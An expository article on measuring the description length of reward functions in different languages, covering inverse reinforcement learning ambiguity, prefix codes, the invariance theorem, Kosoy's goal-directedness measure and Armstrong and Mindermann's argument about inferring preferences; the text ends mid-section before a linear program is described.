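# Measuring the description length of reward functions in different representation languages

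## What it means to count the bits in a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state an agent can be in, or to each state together with the action the agent takes there. Higher numbers are better for the agent. The description length of a reward function is the number of bits in the shortest string that represents it in an agreed language, which may be a programming language, a table of numbers, a list of weights or the parameters of a neural network. This length matters to people who watch a driver, a robot or a worker choosing between jobs and try to infer which reward function the agent is pursuing. Behaviour alone does not determine the answer, so one common approach is to pick the shortest reward function that explains what the agent did. Which function is shortest depends on the language, so the inferred goal may depend on it too.

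### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

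A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state. An agent following a policy collects one reward per step, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Because γ is below 1, early rewards weigh more than late ones and the infinite sum stays finite. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

An agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. It earns 1 for every step that ends in cell 4 and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is ½. From cell 3, an agent that always goes right earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. From cell 2, it earns nothing on the first step and then half of 2, for a total of 1. From cell 1 it earns ½, and from cell 4 it earns 2 by stepping into the wall forever. No other policy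 does better from any cell, so "always go right" is optimal.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose an observer knows the corridor, sees the agent going right, and wants to infer the reward function. This is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) notes that economists have worked on almost the same problem for decades under another name, for example to infer what workers value from the job offers they accept. A reward function is useful because it carries over to new situations better than a record of actions does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

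In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. In the corridor, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including going right. Going right also remains optimal if the reward in cell 4 is 10 instead of 1, if the reward in each cell equals the cell's number, or if every rightward step earns a reward of 1 wherever it ends.

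A subtler family of changes goes by the name of potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Along any path the discounted additions cancel in pairs until only −Φ(starting state) remains. That leftover is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies cannot change. If Φ is the best achievable return from each cell of the corridor (½, 1, 2 and 2), the rewards change like this:

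| Step from | Right, original | Left, original | Right, shaped | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cell 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The original reward function rewards the agent for being in cell 4. The shaped one has no goal cell and only penalizes moving left, by an amount that varies from cell to cell. An observer cannot tell from the agent's behavior in this corridor which of the two reward functions it has.

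How much ambiguity remains depends on how the agent chooses. If the agent chooses at random but favours better actions exponentially, two reward functions on states and actions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang proves half of this result and credits the other half to earlier work by economists and computer scientists. Potential shaping leaves one free number per state, however long the observer watches. The corridor has eight state-action rewards, and perfect knowledge of the agent's choice probabilities determines only four combinations of them. An agent that always takes a best action reveals less about its rewards. For that case, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a wider class of changes that preserve behaviour, which can alter the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions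 optimal. Rewards for steps the agent never takes add further ambiguity, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes precise.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Econometricians often assume the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Kang notes that in a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. Ng and Russell instead looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a third criterion, Occam's razor, to rewards that vary over time, and seeks the one that changes value least often among all those that fit. Counting these changes is a rough way of counting bits, and a proper count requires a code.

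### Codes and priors

A description language is a code that assigns bit strings to reward functions so that a reader can recover each function from its string. Each string is finite, so a language can describe at most countably many reward functions, and real-valued rewards must first be rounded to some precision.

Giving each goal a different string does not guarantee that a reader can recover the goals. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an example with four symbols that can be adapted to four possible goals, one for each cell of the corridor. Let the strings for cells 1 to 4 be 10, 110, 1 and 0. Then 110 could mean cell 2, or cell 3 followed by cell 1, or cell 3 twice and then cell 4. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 avoid this ambiguity because none of them is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code, and its reader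 always knows where a description ends. Marking the end with a blank space instead would add a third symbol that the bit count leaves out.

If the strings in a prefix code have lengths L₁, L₂, …, then the sum of 2^(−L) over all of them is at most 1. This is called the Kraft inequality. To see why it holds, let each string stand for the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that string. A string of length L covers an interval of width 2^(−L). Since no string begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 in the example reach the limit exactly, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.

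These are also the conditions on a probability distribution, which is why counting bits matters for inference. Given a code with lengths L(R), one can set the prior probability of each reward function R, its probability before any observation, to 2^(−L(R)). Conversely, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of coding theory that any distribution P yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(R) rounded up, which adds at most one bit. So an observer who picks a description language has also picked a prior. A reward function that is one bit shorter than a rival has twice its prior probability, and one that is ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the rival's.

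Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show how to add the observed actions. They suppose that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Each candidate reward function then gives the recorded actions a definite probability, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

posterior odds of R₁ over R₂ = 2^(L(R₂) − L(R₁)) × P(actions | R₁) / P(actions | R₂)

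Taking logarithms turns this into a sum of bits. The most probable reward function minimises L(R) − log₂ P(actions | R), the bits for the reward plus the bits for the behaviour given the reward. In their grid-world test, Orseau and colleagues gave equal weight to four candidate goals, each a coloured balloon, which is equivalent to giving each goal a two-bit code.

Suppose that in some language the zero reward takes 1 bit and "cell 4 gives reward" takes 6, and let ε be 0.1. Under the zero reward the agent is indifferent, so each rightward step has probability ½ and adds 1 bit. Under "cell 4 gives reward", each step has probability 1 − ε = 0.9 and adds about 0.15 bits. After five steps to the right, the zero reward still has the shorter total, 6 bits against 6.8. After six steps the totals are 7 and 6.9, so the steps outweigh the 5-bit difference in description length and the attribution changes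 to "cell 4 gives reward".

If we replace the zero reward with one that rewards every rightward step, the new reward function also gives each rightward step a probability of 0.9. However many steps the observer records, the behaviour takes the same number of bits to encode under both hypotheses, so the difference in L(R) alone decides between them. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes the same asymmetry in statistics generally. There is only one reasonable code for the data given a probabilistic hypothesis, but there is no such natural choice for the hypotheses themselves, and a hypothesis that is long under one code can be quite short under another.

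In any language, at most 2^k reward functions can have a description length of k bits or less, because each of them contributes at least 2^(−k) to a sum that cannot exceed 1. (Without the prefix condition, the limit would be 2^(k+1) − 1, the number of binary strings of at most k bits.) For example, a corridor of 20 cells where each cell has a reward of 0 or 1 has 2^20 possible reward functions, and at most one in 1,024 of them can have a description of ten bits or fewer. A language's designer can choose which reward functions get short descriptions, but cannot give short descriptions to most of them.

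### The invariance theorem

A famous result appears to remove the dependence on language. It concerns universal languages, which are programming languages in which one can write every computable function, including an interpreter for any other language. Description length in a universal language is known as Kolmogorov complexity. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages U and V there is a number c such that, for every reward function R that a program can compute,

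|L_U(R) − L_V(R)| ≤ c

where c depends on U and V but not on R. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the theorem independently in the 1960s.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which is a program that reads whatever follows it as a V-program and runs it. Let a be the interpreter's length in bits, and let q be the shortest V-program for any given reward function R. The interpreter followed by q is a U-program for R with length a + L_V(R). The shortest U-program for R is no longer than this, so L_U(R) ≤ L_V(R) + a. By the same argument, an interpreter for U written in V, of length b, gives L_V(R) ≤ L_U(R) + b. The constant c is the larger of a and b. Textbooks usually state the result for strings, but *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) gives the version for functions, which is the one that applies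 to reward functions.

The proof relies on U accepting the V-program unchanged, so that each bit of the program adds only one bit to U's input. Bédard describes a machine that can simulate every other machine but accepts input only as a run of ones, so a 20-bit program becomes a run of more than a million. The theorem fails for this machine even though it can compute everything computable. To be universal in the sense the theorem requires, a language must also be able to accept programs written in other languages without padding them.

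The theorem is more useful when c, the bound on the extra bits needed to rewrite a reward function in the other language, is small. No general limit on c exists. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the standard construction, which alters a universal language so that one very short string triggers a long program of your choice. The altered language is still universal, but the chosen object now has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use such a language in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* as a caveat to their theorem about human preferences. In a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov supposed that estimates from "reasonable" languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and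 randomness* (2021) observes that a single bound covers all the constants if we admit only languages whose interpreters run on small machines.

Hundreds of bits are negligible next to the text of an encyclopaedia, but they far exceed the reward functions of a small environment, which may take ten or fifty bits each. Goal attribution depends on the difference in description length between two candidates, and moving from U to V can change that difference by as much as a + b bits. With interpreters of 100 bits each, the prior odds between two goals can shift by a factor of 2^200 without violating the theorem. Grünwald objects more generally that the theorem guarantees almost nothing for small samples, so the chosen hypothesis may depend on details of syntax.

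The standard reply, that evidence accumulates while c stays fixed, is right for prediction. Orseau and colleagues note that when the task is to predict what a system will do next, the influence of the prior fades quickly as the record grows. But more evidence from the corridor does not help the observer choose between "cell 4 gives reward" and "every rightward step gives reward". Both assign the same probability to everything the agent does there, so the prior odds are unchanged after a million steps. To separate them, the observer would need a different environment, such as one where the cell that gives reward lies to the left.

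Orseau and colleagues mention that invariance also fails if the prior penalises computation time as well as program length. Running a program through an interpreter takes extra time, so a fixed number of extra bits no longer covers the penalty for translation.

### Languages too weak for an interpreter

Most languages people use to write rewards are not universal. One reason is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, as Bédard proves in his notes. Grünwald's practical advice is to use a language weak enough that one can always find the shortest description, and to accept that some regular patterns will then never compress. Tables, lists of weights and small grammars are languages of this kind.

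The proof that switching languages adds at most a constant c to a description's length starts by writing an interpreter for one language in the other. A table has only a slot for each state, so nobody can write an interpreter in it. Without an interpreter, no fixed preamble can make descriptions from another language usable in a table, and the proof doesn't apply.

Some bound still exists whenever the state space is finite and rewards can take only finitely many values. There are then finitely many reward functions, so if both languages can express all of them, the largest difference in length is finite. But it can be as large as the lengths themselves. For example, in a corridor of n cells, each with reward 0 or 1, a plain table uses one bit per cell, so every reward function takes n bits. In a second language, the string 0 means "only the last cell has reward 1", and a string that starts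 with 1 continues with the ordinary table. This is also a prefix code, but it shortens the description of that one reward function from n bits to 1 and lengthens all the others from n to n + 1.

The largest difference between the two languages is therefore n − 1 bits, nearly the whole length of the table entry, and it grows with the corridor. The choice of language affects goal attribution just as much. If the agent always goes right, its behavior fits both a reward for only the last cell and a reward for the whole right half of the corridor. These two reward functions have the same length in the plain table, but the first is n bits shorter in the language with the extra word. For 20 cells, that gives it prior odds of about a million to one over the second. Between two universal languages, the shift would never exceed a fixed number of bits however long the corridor became, because a short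 program can pick out the last of n cells for every n.

One direction of the invariance theorem still holds. A universal language can express a short program that reads tables, so a reward function's description length in that language exceeds the length of its table by at most a constant. The constant is independent of n only if the observer supplies the description of the environment and its bits are not counted. Otherwise, the program must also specify the number of cells. The reverse inequality fails. For example, a function that rewards only the last cell takes a few bits to describe in the universal language but n bits in the table.

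A weaker guarantee holds for some pairs of bounded languages. Yang and colleagues say that one language dominates another if, for some fixed C, no description is more than C times as long in the first language as in the second. This is a much looser limit than a fixed number of extra bits. With C = 2, a 500-bit description may grow to 1,000 bits. They also stress that domination protects predictive accuracy only on data like the data already seen. The shortest rule that fits that data may still differ between the two languages, and the two rules may disagree on other data.

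In the extreme case, a language cannot express a reward function, so the function has infinite description length and a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the observed behaviour, so no behaviour can raise the function's probability above zero.

Excluding a class of rules is sometimes desirable. Yang and colleagues trained one neural network learner to read the whole written record of a nested calculation and another to read only the current subproblem, which gives infinite length to any rule that relies on the surrounding text. In one test, a number elsewhere in the record matched the answer throughout training, and both learners scored 100%. When the number no longer matched, the unrestricted learner fell to 7% and the restricted one to 87.3%. This only illustrates the point, since trained networks do not literally search for the shortest string,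 but the restriction clearly kept the second learner away from a wrong rule that fit the training data.

An exclusion can also remove the right answer. A table with one number per cell cannot express "every rightward step gives a reward", because that reward depends on the action. An observer who uses such a table will never conclude that the agent in the corridor is rewarded just for moving right, even if it is.

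## Universal programming languages

A universal programming language can express every reward function that a program can compute, including "every rightward step gives a reward", which a table with one number per cell cannot express. It can also express policies and planning methods, so an observer can compare the length of a goal with the length of the behaviour it would explain. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses this comparison to define how strongly a policy aims at a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use it to argue that description length cannot reveal what a person wants.

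### Short goals behind long policies

Michele Campolo uses mazes to give the basic intuition. A policy written as a plain list needs one entry per square, so the list grows with the maze, and most such lists have no shorter description. A reward function can instead give 1 at the exit and the same small penalty everywhere else. A program for it only has to recognise the exit on a map of the maze, so its length is the same for mazes of any size. The reward function is a compressed form of the behaviour because this program, combined with a standard search or learning program, produces the whole route-finding policy.

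Behaviour can have a short description without having a goal, though. A policy that takes the same action in every state, such as "always go right" in the four-cell corridor, has a very short program, yet few people would say that it pursues anything. Having a goal seems to depend on the reward function being short while the policy is long.

### Kosoy's measure

Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in some fixed universal language. A naive test would count a policy π as goal-directed if it is optimal for some reward function. Every policy passes, because one can always write a reward function that pays only for the actions π takes. Kosoy's measure subtracts the cost of writing the reward function:

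1. Choose a reward function R and a prior ζ, which gives a probability to each way the environment might respond to the agent.
2. Work out the expected return of π under R and ζ.
3. Among all policies whose expected return is at least as high, find the one with the shortest program.
4. From the length of that program, subtract K(R) and the cost of the prior.

The goal-directed intelligence of π is the largest result that any choice of R and ζ gives. In other words, π scores at least g if there are some R and ζ such that every policy π′ that does as well as π satisfies

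K(π′) ≥ K(R) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) penalizes a prior ζ for differing from a default, the Solomonoff prior ζ₀, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. It is the average of log₂(ζ₀/ζ) under ζ₀, so it is high when ζ assigns very low probability to something that is likely under ζ₀. Without this term, one could justify any behaviour by choosing a prior on which every other behaviour leads to disaster.

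The third step looks for the policy with the shortest program that does as well, so needless complexity does not raise the score. Simple behaviour also scores low. "Always go right" is itself a candidate in that search, and its program is only a few bits long, so its score cannot exceed a few bits under any reward function. By this measure, the agent in the corridor has almost no goal.

A reward function that copies the policy fails for a similar reason. Let R_π give 1 for each action that π would take and 0 for all others. Given a program for R_π, one can recover π by trying each action and keeping the one that gets reward 1. This procedure adds a fixed number of bits, e, so K(π) ≤ K(R_π) + e. Since π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π, its score under R_π is at most e, however complicated π is.

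A critic objected that turning a policy into a reward function in this way adds very little description length, so every policy maximises some reward with minimal overhead. It also seemed to follow that a policy could never be much more complex than its reward function. Kosoy replied that this holds only for the reward function built from the policy. Other reward functions can be far shorter than any policy that does equally well, and the measure is meant to find those. An overhead near zero therefore counts as a failure, because a good score requires a strongly negative overhead.

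That answers the objection, but it isn't obvious that such reward functions exist. Suppose a 50,000-byte program trains a chess-playing network whose parameters fill a billion bytes. The trained player's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because K ignores running time and a program can retrain the network before its first move, even if that takes a year. A program that searches every line of play to the end is shorter still. If R and ζ are both computable, a program that finds the best policy for them has about K(R) + K(ζ) bits. Planning adds running time but no bits, so the K of a chess player doesn't reflect how difficult chess is.

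Kosoy first concluded that the measure would be empty unless it also counted computation, but later withdrew this conclusion. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of computable environments, but no program can compute the mixture, so no program can plan perfectly with it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of the underlying fact that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern, as an ideal mixture would. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, another program can generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. The measure is therefore not empty, but only an uncomputable policy can have an unlimited score.

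### Charging for computation

Kosoy's other version puts a price on computation. It treats the agent as a finite machine that receives an input, updates its internal state and produces an output. A circuit of logic gates performs each update, and a program P prints the circuit. This gives five costs:

| Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | Length of P |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit |
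| Computation space | Depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of internal states, whichever is larger |
| Precomputation time | Time P takes to print the circuit |
| Precomputation space | Memory P needs to print the circuit |

Precomputation corresponds roughly to training a system, and computation to running it afterwards. The total complexity C is a weighted sum of the five quantities, with the two times entering as logarithms and description given a weight of 1. C then replaces K in the definition of g, which is otherwise unchanged, and the default prior weights each environment by 2^(−C).

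Because of the logarithms, searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to the score as writing down an n-bit answer. Suppose a lock opens only for the 40-bit key that a short scrambling routine turns into forty zeros, and there is no quicker way to find the key than trying them all. The reward function "the lock is open" is short. A policy that enters the right key at the first attempt must either contain the key, which adds 40 bits of description, or search for it, which adds about 40 to the logarithm of the time. If time also has a weight of 1, the policy scores about 40, ignoring the prior's contribution. Under K it would score about zero, because the search program is short and K does not count running time.

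This version gives more credit for the kind of difficulty that people associate with intelligence, but the observer now has to choose four weights as well as a language. It also has less protection from the invariance theorem, because P's running time depends on the programming language, although the circuit's size does not.

### What stays the same when the language changes

For the version without computation costs, Kosoy claims that g changes by at most a constant, O(1), between universal languages, as K does. She contrasts this with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. With a badly chosen language, the agent that maximises the Legg–Hutter measure may repeat one action forever because it expects any other to lead to an inescapable "hell".

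The invariance theorem applies directly to K(π′) and K(R), but not to the cost of the prior. That cost is an average weighted by ζ₀, and a change of language can multiply those weights by a factor. If ζ gives a hypothesis probability 2^(−100), the hypothesis adds about 50 bits to the cost when its default weight is ½ and about 25 when it is ¼. With probability 2^(−1,000), it adds about 500 and 250 bits. The difference depends on ζ, so the O(1) claim does not follow from the invariance theorem alone.

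Even if a policy's highest score were stable across languages, the goa reward function represents might not be. Suppose two reward functions both bring a policy close to its highest score, and one is ten bits shorter. Switching languages can reverse their order while changing the highest score by only a constant. Kosoy conjectured that this matters little for highly intelligent agents, because any two goals that explain such an agent would lead to nearly interchangeable behaviour. She later judged the formal statement probably false, though she thought a variant might hold. Her aim was to help an agent do better at what it is already trying to do, which does not require a unique reward function.

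### Planners and rewards

Kosoy's measure scores a policy higher if it achieves a high return. People often act against their own interests, so Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any relation between reward and action. They define a planner as a function p that maps a reward function to a policy. A planner may be rational, biased or perverse. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, to remove every other source of uncertainty.

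Compatibility alone does not narrow down R, since a planner that returns π for every input is compatible with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how poorly a helper who wants to maximise the person's reward could do without knowing R. For any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which its return falls short of the best possible by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

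The natural remedy is to prefer the shortest pair. Three "degenerate" pairs stand in the way, together with the negation of whichever pair is correct. In the corridor they look like this:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Looks ahead and maximises return | 1 for each step that ends in cell 4 |
| Indifferent (degenerate) | Goes right whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere |
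| Greedy (degenerate) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each rightward step |
| Anti-greedy (degenerate) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each rightward step |
| Negated | Looks ahead and minimises return | −1 for each step that ends in cell 4 |

All five pairs produce "always go right", but they imply very different ways to help the agent. Someone who accepted the negated pair would try to keep the agent out of cell 4.

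### The proof and its condition on the language

The proof uses four operations that turn any compatible pair into one of its rivals:

- F₁ applies the planner to the reward function to obtain π, builds the planner that always returns π, and adds the zero reward.
- F₂ obtains π, builds the reward function R_π that pays for π's actions, and adds the greedy planner.
- F₃ does the same as F₂ and then reverses both the planner and the reward function.
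- F₄ reverses the planner and the reward function of the original pair.

Write K_L for description length in a language L. The F-complexity of L is the largest number of bits that any of these operations can add:

F-complexity of L = max over (p, R) and i of [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)]

Armstrong and Mindermann call L "c-reasonable" if its F-complexity is at most c. To prove the theorem, let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π. Applying F₁, F₂ or F₃ to it gives one of the degenerate pairs and adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. F₄ negates a pair, also adding at most c bits, and applying it again restores the original. The lengths of a pair and its negation therefore differ by at most c bits.

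In a universal language each operation is a fixed program, so the F-complexity is always finite. The condition is therefore restrictive only if c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c should be small because negation is trivial and argmax, which finds the best action, needs little more than a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

Pairs within c bits of the minimum can still differ greatly in probability. With c = 20, the plausible pair could be 20 bits shorter than its negation, and so about a million times as probable. This is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. In a language with equally short words for "maximise" and "minimise", the two pairs are equally long.

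Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the informal version of their theorem is false for some languages. For example, a language could encode the correct pair as the single symbol 0 and every other pair as a very long string. Applying F₁ to the correct pair would then produce a pair with a very long encoding, so the language has a huge F-complexity and is not c-reasonable for any small c. The correct pair also has the shortest encoding only because the language's designer already knew which pair was correct.

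Less contrived languages can break the condition too. In a language where argmax takes a lot of code, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs become long, but the indifferent pair stays short because it doesn't use argmax. The look-ahead planner does use it, so in the corridor this language lengthens the plausible explanation but not "goes right whatever the reward function".

It is more useful to choose a language in which reversing a planner makes the description longer. If reversal adds ten bits, the plausible pair has prior odds of about a thousand to one over its negation. At the extreme, the language can describe only reward functions, with the planner fixed as a maximiser, as is often done in inverse reinforcement learning. The negated pair then has no description, and the theorem no longer applies. But the observer has assumed that people pursue reward rather than avoid it. Armstrong and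 Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and they argue that it cannot be inferred from any amount of observed behaviour.

Kosoy's measure also makes such an assumption. Under a zero reward, every policy does equally well, including the simplest one, so the indifferent pair scores nothing. The greedy pair's reward function is a copy of the policy, so the pair scores at most e bits. Reversing a reward function makes its best policy the worst, so the simplest policy again does at least as well. The measure rules out all these explanations because it defines a goal as something the agent is good at achieving.

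### Is the right explanation longer?

The proof shows that degenerate pairs are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would recognise as correct is longer. Their main argument is that a correct pair must specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to reproduce the size of each such effect, and the pair must also separate mistakes from preferences. People disagree about where to draw that line, across cultures and even with themselves, which suggests that drawing it requires information that the behaviour does not contain.

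Critics reply that a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If human behaviour comes from a planner acting on a reward function, the shortest program for π may contain both. The indifferent pair would then have to contain them too, plus a few bits for the wrapper, which would make it longer than the correct pair. The counterargument is that the correct pair yields a detailed account of which actions are mistakes, and nobody has found a short program that extracts this account from the policy. This is evidence against the critics' view, but well short of a proof. The result about negation holds however long the correct pair is, so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

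Simple repairs do not help much. Banning the three degenerate pairs leaves hybrids, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest. Adding running time to the complexity does not remove the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as π. The greedy pair would be slow if it ran π once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code can recognise the copied policy and run it only once.

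### How large the constant is

Both arguments rely on constants that theory leaves unspecified, but a very compact language gives an idea of their size. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) describes a binary code for lambda calculus, a minimal language built entirely from functions, and uses it to obtain explicit bounds on program length. The programmer Justine (2022) reports that this language's interpreter, written in the language itself, is 232 bits long. Her virtual machine for running such programs takes 521 bytes, or 4,168 bits.

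An interpreter for a different language may be longer or shorter, but 232 bits is far more than the difference in description length between rival goals in a small environment. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity (2024)* reports that its reference language and other models of computation gave different complexity estimates.

### The search for a natural language

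If one universal language were more natural than the rest, everyone could use it and the constant would not matter. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tries to find one by asking how easily machines imitate each other. On this view, a machine is unnatural if it is hard to imitate. For example, a contrived machine might print a particular string of a million random bits whenever its input is 0. It needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary universal machine, but the ordinary machine needs the million-bit string to imitate it.

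Müller defines a random walk on universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one bit and then acts as a new machine on the rest of the input. At least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine. If both do, a coin flip determines the next machine. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, these would measure how natural each machine is, and averaging complexity over machines with these frequencies as weights would give a measure that depends on no single language.

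The walk does not settle into stable frequencies. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which each machine leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain, so the walk may enter the chain and never return. He compares this to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but the choice of set is then arbitrary.

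A second, more widely applicable argument is based on computable renamings of the strings that machines print. Renaming every machine's output doesn't change how the machines imitate one another, so if one collection of machines passes Müller's test, its renamed version passes too. For reward functions, renaming could mean numbering the corridor's cells differently, or swapping the string for "cell 4 gives reward" with the string for "every rightward step gives a reward". Müller concludes that no method can eliminate the constant. His theorems prove this for his own method, but for other methods the argument is only plausible.

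Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, examine a different restriction, that a language must be able to run every other language's programs by adding a fixed prefix to them. This is a stronger condition than satisfying the invariance theorem. They prove that for every language that satisfies the weaker condition, some language that satisfies the stronger one assigns exactly the same complexities, so the restriction excludes some languages without excluding any way of assigning complexities. They also note that some universal languages assign only even complexities and others only odd ones.

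Success at prediction does not single out a language either. Sterkenburg shows that, on any sequence, a mixture of predictors loses at most −log₂ w bits more than any predictor in it with initial weight w. The proof works for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs.

### Bits that nobody can count

Even after choosing a language, an observer cannot compute K. *The World Is Bigger! (2025)* describes the standard workaround, which is to run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one found so far that produces the object. The length of that program is an upper bound on K that tightens over time, but the observer never knows how far it is from the true value. If the search has found a 40-bit program for one reward function and a 45-bit program for another, more searching may reveal that the second function has the shorter program.

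Lower bounds on K are harder to obtain than upper bounds. Bauwens and colleagues explain that no program can approximate K to within a constant, and that any program that produces only valid lower bounds has a fixed limit that those bounds never exceed. This restricts Kosoy's measure because a policy with a score of g must have a complexity of at least g. A method that certified high scores would therefore also certify high complexities, so any computable method can certify scores only up to some ceiling. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the problem because their proof bounds differences in K without using its value.

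People have still proposed K as a practical measure. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) include goal complexity among four properties that regulators should consider. In a footnote, they suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it, but they don't specify a language. They also list alternatives such as entropy and the computing resources the goal requires. Their six levels of goal complexity, numbered from 0, instead use verbal criteria, such as whether an agent can break a goal into subgoals. They place the Go-playing program AlphaGo at level 2 and Waymo's self-driving car at level 4.

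Those criteria mostly concern how hard a goal is to achieve, which can differ greatly from how long its description is. The rules for winning at Go fit into a short program, although playing well is very hard. In Kosoy's terms, K(R) is small for AlphaGo, and only the version of her measure that accounts for computation reflects the difficulty.

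## Tables with one entry per state

The length of a table is easy to compute, unlike that of the shortest program. If an environment has N states and each entry takes b bits, the table takes N × b bits, whether it assigns reward to one goal cell, assigns none or contains random noise. All the tables that explain an agent's behaviour therefore have the same length, so an observer can't choose among them by looking for the shortest.

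### Sixteen tables for one corridor

Suppose each cell of the four-cell corridor has a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent earns on every step that ends there. This gives 16 possible tables of four bits each, where 0001 means a reward in cell 4 alone. Six tables make "always go right" optimal: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1111. Long observation can provide evidence against some of them. Under 0011, for example, an agent in cell 4 loses nothing by stepping back to cell 3, so it would be a coincidence if it never did. But 0001 and 0101 both make right the only best action in every cell, so the agent's behaviour can't distinguish them, and neither can length, since both are four bits long.

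All 16 tables have the same length, but some policies are optimal under more of them than others. Six tables make "always go right" optimal, while only 0000 and 1111 make it optimal to go right from cells 1 and 3 and left from cells 2 and 4. An observer who gives every table the same prior probability therefore expects the first policy more than the second before seeing any behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) finds this bias in the uniform prior that many Bayesian methods use, and constructs priors without it.

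### The succinctness claim

In a plain table, a reward function usually takes more bits to write down than a policy. This contradicts Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct" definition of a task, which *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* still gives as the premise of inverse reinforcement learning. A policy that picks one of A actions in each state needs only log₂ A bits per state. In the corridor, the policy takes 4 bits and a reward table with 8-bit entries takes 32. There are more than four billion such tables and only 16 policies, so most of the bits record differences that don't affect behaviour. In a grid of 256 cells with five actions, the policy takes about 594 bits and the 8-bit reward table takes 2,048.

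The claim requires a language in which simple rewards have short descriptions. A table can be such a language if some entries take fewer bits than others, which requires a non-uniform prior on the entries.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell did not count bits, but their method for choosing a table contains a penalty that translates into them. The method is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it for standard software. It has four parts:

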